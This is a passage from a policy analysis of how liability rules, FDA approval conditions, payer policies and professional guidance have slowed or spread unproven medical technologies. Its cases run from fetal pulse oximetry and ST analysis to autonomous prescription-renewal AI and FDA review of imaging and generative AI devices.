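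A hospital that substantially modifies a product can legally become its manufacturer. This could deter hospitals from retraining an AI system on their own patients' data, even though this might make it more accurate. In the United States, Baker Donelson points to a similar rule in the Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft that would treat organisations that substantially modify an AI system as its developers. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Neither proposal would reduce a doctor's legal risk from declining to use an AI tool.

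The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to help people sue over carelessness involving AI. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Withdrawing the proposal probably made little difference to the tools discussed here. Its preamble excluded cases in which AI only advised a person who then made the decision, which is how most hospitals use diagnostic software. For systems that act on their own, the proposal would have raised the legal risk of using them without changing the risk of not using them, so it would have slowed adoption.

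### Insuring an AI that prescribes

Utah is testing prescription renewals in which no doctor makes the individual decision. Doctronic uses AI to renew common prescriptions there and carries its own malpractice insurance, but doctors had to review its first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Tanner reports that Utah was considering shared liability.

The AMA has long argued for part of this arrangement. In an earlier policy quoted by Nashville Medical News, it said that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability when their systems fail or misdiagnose. But in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, it says that AI itself should not hold a medical licence.

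If Doctronic and its insurer pay for the AI's mistakes, they have a reason to limit it to renewals that it handles well. The insurer can compare claims against the AI with those against doctors and raise its price if the AI does worse. This is more useful than a liability shield because those who profit from the tool still pay for its errors. But renewing familiar medicines is likely to cause few injuries, so it could take years for claims to reveal a modest problem.

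The arrangement could still attract clinics for legal reasons. A clinic that hands its renewals to an insured company may shed some of its own legal risk, even if patients gain only convenience. Under shared liability, the clinic would keep part of that risk and so have a reason to check the company's record before sending patients to it. Clinics are less likely to adopt the AI for fear of being sued for not using it, because a doctor can renew the same prescription and the patient would struggle to show that the AI would have done it better.

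## Controls on sale, payment and clinical guidance

Damages caps, safe harbours and no-fault funds change what happens after an injury. Regulators, insurers and professional bodies can act earlier, because they influence what companies may sell, what hospitals can bill for and what doctors regard as good practice. A counterweight is any measure that stops a technology from spreading ahead of the evidence that it helps. It has worked if the technology stayed rare or became less common and patients did no worse. Patient outcomes matter because a rule can also block a useful technology. For example, American anaesthetists might still be working without pulse oximeters if they had waited for trials to show fewer deaths.

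### Fetal pulse oximetry

The fetal pulse oximeter is the clearest success for these controls. Once the mother's waters had broken, staff passed a sensor through the cervix and rested it against the baby's face, where it continuously measured the oxygen in the blood. Its designers hoped to make up for the fetal monitor's false alarms. If the monitor's tracing looked alarming but the baby had plenty of oxygen, the doctor could let labour continue instead of operating.

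The FDA took the question to an advisory panel in July 1996, then told manufacturers it would expect evidence of clinical utility as well as accuracy. This went beyond its usual test, which Thacker described as whether a product does what its maker claims. In May 2000 the agency approved the first such device, Nellcor's OxiFirst fetal oxygen monitor, on condition that Nellcor study its effectiveness and its influence on caesareans. That account comes from *Technology for Monitoring Fetal Oxygen During Labor Offers No Apparent Benefit*, a press release from NICHD, the federal child health institute that ran the later trial.

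The approval rested on one trial of 1,010 women whose fetal heart tracings already looked worrying. *Fetal pulse oximetry* (2004), a review for practising obstetricians, reports that doctors performed caesareans for suspected distress on 4.5 percent of women with the oximeter and 10.2 percent without it. But caesareans for stalled labour were more common with the oximeter, and the overall caesarean rate was 29 percent with it and 26 percent without. Doctors may have distrusted the oximeter, operated anyway and recorded a different reason. The sensor may also have stopped some babies turning into a good position for birth.

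The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) declined to endorse the device. In 2005 the college was still advising against it because it feared that a normal reading could falsely reassure staff (Coughlin and Huntzinger, 2005, *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*). Only about 10 percent of American obstetric units had the technology in 2002.

Bloom, Spong and colleagues (2006), in *Fetal Pulse Oximetry and Cesarean Delivery*, then tested it on 5,341 women having their first baby at 14 university hospitals. Staff tried to place a sensor in every woman. The monitor displayed the readings for a random half, while a computer recorded and hid them for the rest, so any difference between the groups would come from the information itself. Doctors performed caesareans on 26.3 percent of the women whose readings were displayed and 27.5 percent of the others, a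 difference that could easily be chance, and the babies in both groups were in similar condition. Low oxygen readings were common even among babies with normal heart rates. Staff could not position the sensor in 170 cases, and in 40 cases inserting it slowed the baby's heart.

HospiMedica's *Fetal Blood Oxygen Monitor Found Ineffective* reports that Nellcor stopped making the monitor in January 2006 for lack of interest. The researchers published their trial results that November, so their publication cannot explain the poor sales. The trial did show that women and babies had lost little or nothing from the device being rarely used.

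They may have lost a small benefit. ACOG's *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025) cites a later analysis that left out one smaller trial and Bloom's trial, which had not told doctors how to act on a low reading. In the remaining studies, the odds of a caesarean were 39 percent lower with the oximeter. That result is fragile because the analysis dropped the largest trial, but ACOG thinks further research on how to respond to the readings could be worthwhile.

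### ST analysis

STAN, the Swedish system that also analyses the electrical signal from the baby's heart, met the same obstacles. It looks for changes in the ST segment, a part of each heartbeat that can shift when the heart muscle is short of oxygen. In the Swedish trial, it cut the number of babies with a dangerous build-up of acid by 54 percent.

In 2002 an FDA panel accepted that the trial had shown STAN to be safe and effective, but advised against approval because Swedish and American doctors managed labour differently. The agency asked for studies showing that American staff could learn the system. It approved STAN almost four years after the first rejection, according to MDedge's *FDA Approves Fetal Heart Monitor; ACOG Balks*. Doctors had to pass a written test, handle at least five practice cases and then pass an oral exam. The manufacturer had to report deaths, brain injuries and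 the number of women monitored every year, so that the FDA could calculate rates. It did not have to report caesareans, although the panel had asked for those figures.

ACOG again refused to endorse the technology "until it's proved efficacious". Gary Hankins, who chaired the responsible committee, pointed out that other technologies that were supposed to prevent brain damage at birth had failed to do so.

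*A randomized trial of intrapartum fetal ECG ST-segment analysis* (2015), an American trial of 11,108 women, supported that caution. Michael Belfort and colleagues used the same design as Bloom's team, hiding the extra information from staff in one group. About 0.9 percent of babies had a poor outcome when staff could see the analysis and 0.7 percent when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Caesarean rates were 16.9 percent when staff could see it and 16.2 percent when they could not. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a review of the field, reports that American hospitals have not widely adopted STAN. ACOG now recommends against routine use of either device.

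### Why fetal monitoring escaped

Timing is part of the explanation. Hospitals bought fetal monitors before Congress gave the FDA its main powers over medical devices in 1976, and Thacker reports that by 1988 the agency had taken no specific action on the monitors under that law. Manufacturers did not have to show that the monitors helped before selling them. The fetal oximeter, by contrast, had to go through an advisory panel, a conditional approval and a large trial while nine in ten units were still not using it.

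Leading obstetricians promoted the monitor in journals and at meetings in the 1970s, but by the early 2000s their college was sceptical of the fetal oximeter. A hospital sued for not having an oximeter could cite the college's advice and the practice of most other units, so the custom rule protected those who waited.

The newer devices, the oximeter and STAN, also only added work, whereas the fetal monitor had saved nurses the work of listening at intervals. They supplemented the tracing instead of replacing it, so staff who used them lost no skills and could easily stop.

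These causes are hard to separate, and the oximeter might have failed because of its awkward sensor even if ACOG had approved of it. But the history of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography suggests that outside support matters, since CAD was about as rare as the oximeter until Medicare began paying extra for it.

Both obstetric devices also count against the idea that fear of lawsuits alone can spread a technology. Obstetricians in the early 2000s were paying high malpractice premiums, and either device would have given them another record to show a jury, but most bought neither.

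### Guidance on low-risk labour

A device that hospitals already use is harder to displace. Britain and the United States both have national guidance that accepts intermittent auscultation in low-risk labour, but in different terms.

NICE tells midwives to offer women at low risk of complications regular listening to the baby's heartbeat. Midwives should explain that continuous monitoring brings a risk of more interventions, which may outweigh its benefits. NICE reserves continuous monitoring mainly for women with listed risk factors, such as a previous caesarean, an epidural or treatment with oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. It also expects a midwife to stay with each woman throughout labour, which makes regular listening possible.

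ACOG is more permissive. Its guideline states that auscultation "may be used" for low-risk patients not receiving oxytocin, after the patient and clinician discuss it, but does not make it the normal choice. The guideline also warns that auscultation requires enough nurses.

American experience suggests that permitting auscultation does little by itself to change practice. According to Thacker, an ACOG committee recommended in April 1988 that the college accept auscultation even for high-risk pregnancies. Coughlin and Huntzinger report that 62 percent of American women in labor were monitored electronically that year, 74 percent in 1992 and 85 percent in 2002. ACOG now puts the figure at nearly 90 percent. An expert panel convened by the National Institutes of Health in 1979 had also accepted auscultation, and Thacker cites research finding that such panels had little measurable effect on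 what doctors did.

A doctor who relies on the permission to use auscultation is also in a weak legal position. *Intrapartum Fetal Monitoring*, an article for American family doctors, recommends auscultation as an option in low-risk labour but describes continuous monitoring as standard practice. A patient's lawyer could quote the second statement to a jury. ACOG says its guideline should not be treated as "a statement of the standard of care", so the guideline is less useful to the defence.

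ACOG has some reason for not going further. It cites a study of 1.7 million American births in which babies whose mothers had electronic monitoring were less likely to die soon after birth. But the study was not randomised, and the women without monitoring may have differed in other ways, for example by arriving at the hospital too late to be monitored. The randomised trials found no such difference. A 2021 analysis of 33 trials, which ACOG also cites, found 17 percent fewer emergency caesareans with auscultation.

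NICE's recommendation doesn't show that British wards listen more and monitor less. Epidurals and oxytocin are common, so many women meet NICE's own list of reasons to monitor. More than 40 percent of births in England are now caesareans, a higher rate than in the United States, though many of these are planned operations that monitoring in labour could not have caused. According to its *Update information*, NICE clarified in November 2025 that late decelerations belong in the most worrying category however long they last. That could lead to more interventions among the women whom staff do monitor.

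The British guidance has a clearer effect on legal risk than the American guidance. A midwife who listens to a low-risk woman's baby at the recommended intervals is following national advice, so English courts are likely to accept that a responsible body of opinion supports her. American guidance permits obstetricians to do the same but does not recommend it.

### Rules for ordering a scan

Decision rules are meant to reduce unnecessary scans by helping doctors identify patients who can safely go without one. The Canadian CT Head Rule, which Ian Stiell and colleagues published in 2001, covers minor head injuries. It lists warning signs such as repeated vomiting, a suspected skull fracture or an age of 65 or more, and a patient with none of them does not need a CT scan.

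Stiell's team later tested the rule in a trial at 12 Canadian emergency departments. Half of them introduced it with teaching sessions and reminders when doctors ordered scans. The share of patients scanned rose from 63 to 76 percent at those hospitals and from 68 to 74 percent at the others. The rule was accurate and the doctors knew about it, but it did not reduce scanning.

Kaiser Permanente, which runs both hospitals and a health insurance plan, had more success with the rule in Southern California. Adam Sharp and colleagues reported in 2018 that after its emergency departments there introduced the rule, the share of head injury patients who got a CT scan fell by about 5 percentage points, and a larger share of the scans found an injury. Kaiser has a financial reason to avoid needless scans because it cannot bill another insurer for them, whereas most American hospitals earn a fee for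 each scan.

A decision rule can also increase scanning. After NICE published one for head injuries in 2003, English hospitals performed more CT scans, because doctors had previously relied on skull x-rays or kept patients in for observation. Whether a rule reduces the use of a technology depends on how often doctors used it before.

Congress tried to attach rules of this kind to payment. A 2014 law required doctors to consult software containing "appropriate use" criteria before ordering a CT, MRI or nuclear scan for a Medicare outpatient. Medicare would not pay for the scan unless the claim showed that the doctor had done so. The programme was due to start in 2017, but Medicare postponed it several times and began a trial period without penalties in 2020. It paused the programme and withdrew the regulations from January 2024 because it had concluded that it could not reliably check the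 consultations through its claims system.

In a Medicare pilot between 2011 and 2013, the software could not match roughly two-thirds of scan orders to any criterion. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated appropriate rose from about 74 to 81 percent. Doctors may have ordered more appropriate scans, or learned which reasons the software would accept. Medicare never enforced the full programme, so nobody knows whether the threat of losing payment would have reduced scanning. The penalty would also have fallen on whoever performed the scan, not on the doctor who chose to order it.

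### Paying only inside a study

Medicare has a stronger tool called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for a treatment only if the patient joins an approved study. The best example predates the formal policy. In the mid-1990s surgeons quickly took up lung-volume-reduction surgery, which removes damaged tissue from the lungs of people with severe emphysema. The evidence for the operation came from selected patients, as it did for marrow transplants in breast cancer. Medicare stopped paying for the operation, then agreed to pay only for patients in a randomised trial.

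The trial recruited 1,218 patients. In 2001 its researchers reported that 16 percent of the patients in one high-risk group had died within 30 days of surgery, compared with none of the similar patients who had medical treatment alone. They stopped enrolling such patients. The final results, in 2003, showed no overall difference in survival, but surgery helped patients whose damage was mainly in the upper lungs and who could exercise very little. Medicare then covered the operation for suitable patients, but surgeons have rarely performed it since.

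This passes both parts of the test, since the operation stayed uncommon and the patients who stood to gain could still have it. The marrow transplant was a similar case with the opposite result, and only about 5 percent of patients were in randomised trials. Medicare covered most people with severe emphysema, so patients had few other ways to get the operation paid for. Breast cancer patients were often younger and had many different insurers, and a jury could punish any of them for refusing to cover the transplant. A family cannot win $77 million in punitive damages from Medicare over a coverage decision, so Medicare could hold out where private insurers gave in.

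Coverage with evidence development is weaker when the approved study is only a registry, which records what happens to treated patients without a comparison group. The policy also has to start before a technology is widely adopted. The separate fee for CAD, for example, ended only after most mammography centres owned the software.

### What the FDA requires of AI

Most medical AI faces a lower bar than the fetal oximeter did, because 510(k) clearance requires only equivalence to an existing product. RSNA, a large society of radiologists, counts more than 1,000 cleared AI algorithms, over 75 percent of them for radiology. Rad AI's *As Healthcare AI Changes On The Fly, FDA Reconsiders How To Keep It Safe*, a post by a company that sells software to radiologists, reports that under a third had any clinical testing. A hospital can therefore learn from clearance that a tool resembles an earlier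 one, and usually how accurate it was on test scans, but seldom whether patients did better.

Some software needs no FDA review. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that does not analyse medical images or signals, as long as it advises a clinician who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA used to treat software that gave a single recommendation as a device, but guidance revised in January 2026 allows such software to go unregulated if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency therefore still regulates PeriWatch Vigilance, which reads signals from a monitor, but may not regulate a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug. The exemption also rests on the assumption that the doctor can catch the software's mistakes, so a patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor is to blame for them.

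Companies have asked for less review of imaging AI too. In October 2025 the developer Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let any company with one cleared detection, diagnosis or triage tool launch similar ones without a new clearance if it monitored them after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns, including uneven performance between devices, false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale. According to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency also thought that one clearance did not prove a company's competence, since the company may not have developed the cleared product itself.

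The FDA's review of its framework for generative AI could change more. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). A system that can answer almost any question has too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the usual way (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). One possible solution is to assess the system's competence much as an examiner would assess a person (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The company would run benchmark tests, confirm the results in clinical use, and then monitor the product in proportion to its risk.

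Comments closed on 19 October, and in mid-November the FDA was still considering whether it needed a new framework. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current methods and avoid extra monitoring that does not reflect a product's risk. For unproven tools, the most important detail is what "clinical confirmation" will mean. If it means checking that a tool's answers are accurate when clinicians use it, a hospital will still not know whether patients benefit. The FDA could go further for the riskiest tools by approving them on condition that the maker runs a trial, as it did with the fetal oximeter.

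### Who could say no

ACOG's October 2025 guideline recommends against "primary reliance" on computerised reading of the fetal heart rate. One deep-learning system it cites identified 79 percent of babies with very acidic blood and correctly cleared 78 percent of the others. If one baby in 100 had such acidic blood, in 10,000 births the software would flag 79 of the 100 affected babies and about 2,180 unaffected ones, so more than 96 percent of its alarms would be false. ACOG also cites a pooled analysis of more than 55,000 patients in which AI did not change how many newborns had acidic blood.

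This wording is weaker than ACOG's advice against *routine use* of the oximeter and STAN. A hospital can run the software on every labour and still say that its staff do not primarily rely on it. PeriGen made this argument in *Discussion Topics in Response to ACOG Clinical Practice Guideline (Number 10)*, describing its product as a complement to clinical judgment. It conceded that no clinical trial has shown that computerised reading improves newborn outcomes, and said it was working with partners on such research. It also cited a 12 percent fall in unexpected complications at Community Health Systems, probably the unnamed health system in New York's announcement. PeriGen calls that work a quality improvement project and mentions no comparison group.

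New York's public hospitals announced their $2.75 million purchase five months after ACOG published its guideline. They may have decided on it before the guideline came out, but they evidently went ahead despite the recommendation.

Radiology has the most AI, so it most needs a sceptical professional body. RSNA opposed the Harrison.ai petition. The American College of Radiology asked the FDA to attach conditions if it granted the petition, including limits on which companies and devices would qualify and more openness about how the tools perform, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. Both positions concern how companies get tools onto the market. To do what ACOG did with the fetal oximeter, a radiology society would have to advise its members against routine use of particular cleared tools until a trial showed a benefit. That advice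 would give a radiologist who declined such a tool a defence in court.

Professional bodies do not always restrain technology. The anaesthetists' society made oximeters compulsory before the trials, and many leading obstetricians campaigned for the fetal monitor. A body independent of the specialty may be more consistent. In 2023 NICE assessed AI software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest x-rays and concluded that more research was needed before hospitals adopted it. Hospitals that already had the software could keep it only if they evaluated it and a clinician reviewed the images. But the British government had set up a £21 million fund that year to help hospitals buy imaging AI, including tools for chest x-rays, so the funding encouraged adoption that the guidance discouraged.

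American payers could use Medicare's approach to lung surgery and pay extra for an AI tool only inside a randomised trial. Medicare has sometimes paid extra outside a trial. In 2020 it agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for software that alerts specialists to a suspected stroke, based on evidence that it sped up treatment. Such a payment can be sensible because delays in treating a stroke harm patients, but it encourages hospitals to buy the tool before a trial has measured how patients recover.

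AI also lacks some of the features that held back the fetal oximeter. Hospitals can often add it to equipment they already own, it needs no awkward sensor, and it may save staff time. In these respects it is closer to the fetal monitor, so the lack of an endorsement alone is less likely to prevent adoption.

| Instrument | Case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional FDA approval and refusal by ACOG | Fetal pulse oximetry | In about 10% of units by 2002, off the market in 2006; a large trial found no loss to patients |
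| FDA training and reporting conditions, and refusal by ACOG | ST analysis | Never widely adopted in the United States; a large trial found no loss to patients |
| Guidance that permits the alternative | Auscultation in American labour wards | Electronic monitoring rose from 62% (1988) to nearly 90% |
| Guidance that makes the alternative the normal choice | Auscultation under NICE | Stronger legal position for midwives; effect on use uncertain |
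| Decision rule | CT after minor head injury | No reduction in a Canadian trial; about 5 points lower at Kaiser |
| Payment that depends on consulting criteria | Medicare's appropriate-use programme | Never enforced, and withdrawn in 2024 |
| Payment only inside a trial | Lung-volume-reduction surgery | Trial completed; surgery rare, and still available to those it helps |
| Ending a separate fee | CAD in mammography | Came after most centres had bought the software |
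| 510(k) clearance | Imaging AI | More than 1,000 AI algorithms cleared, most without clinical testing |
| Advice against primary reliance | AI reading of fetal tracings | Too recent to measure; one large hospital system announced a purchase five months later |
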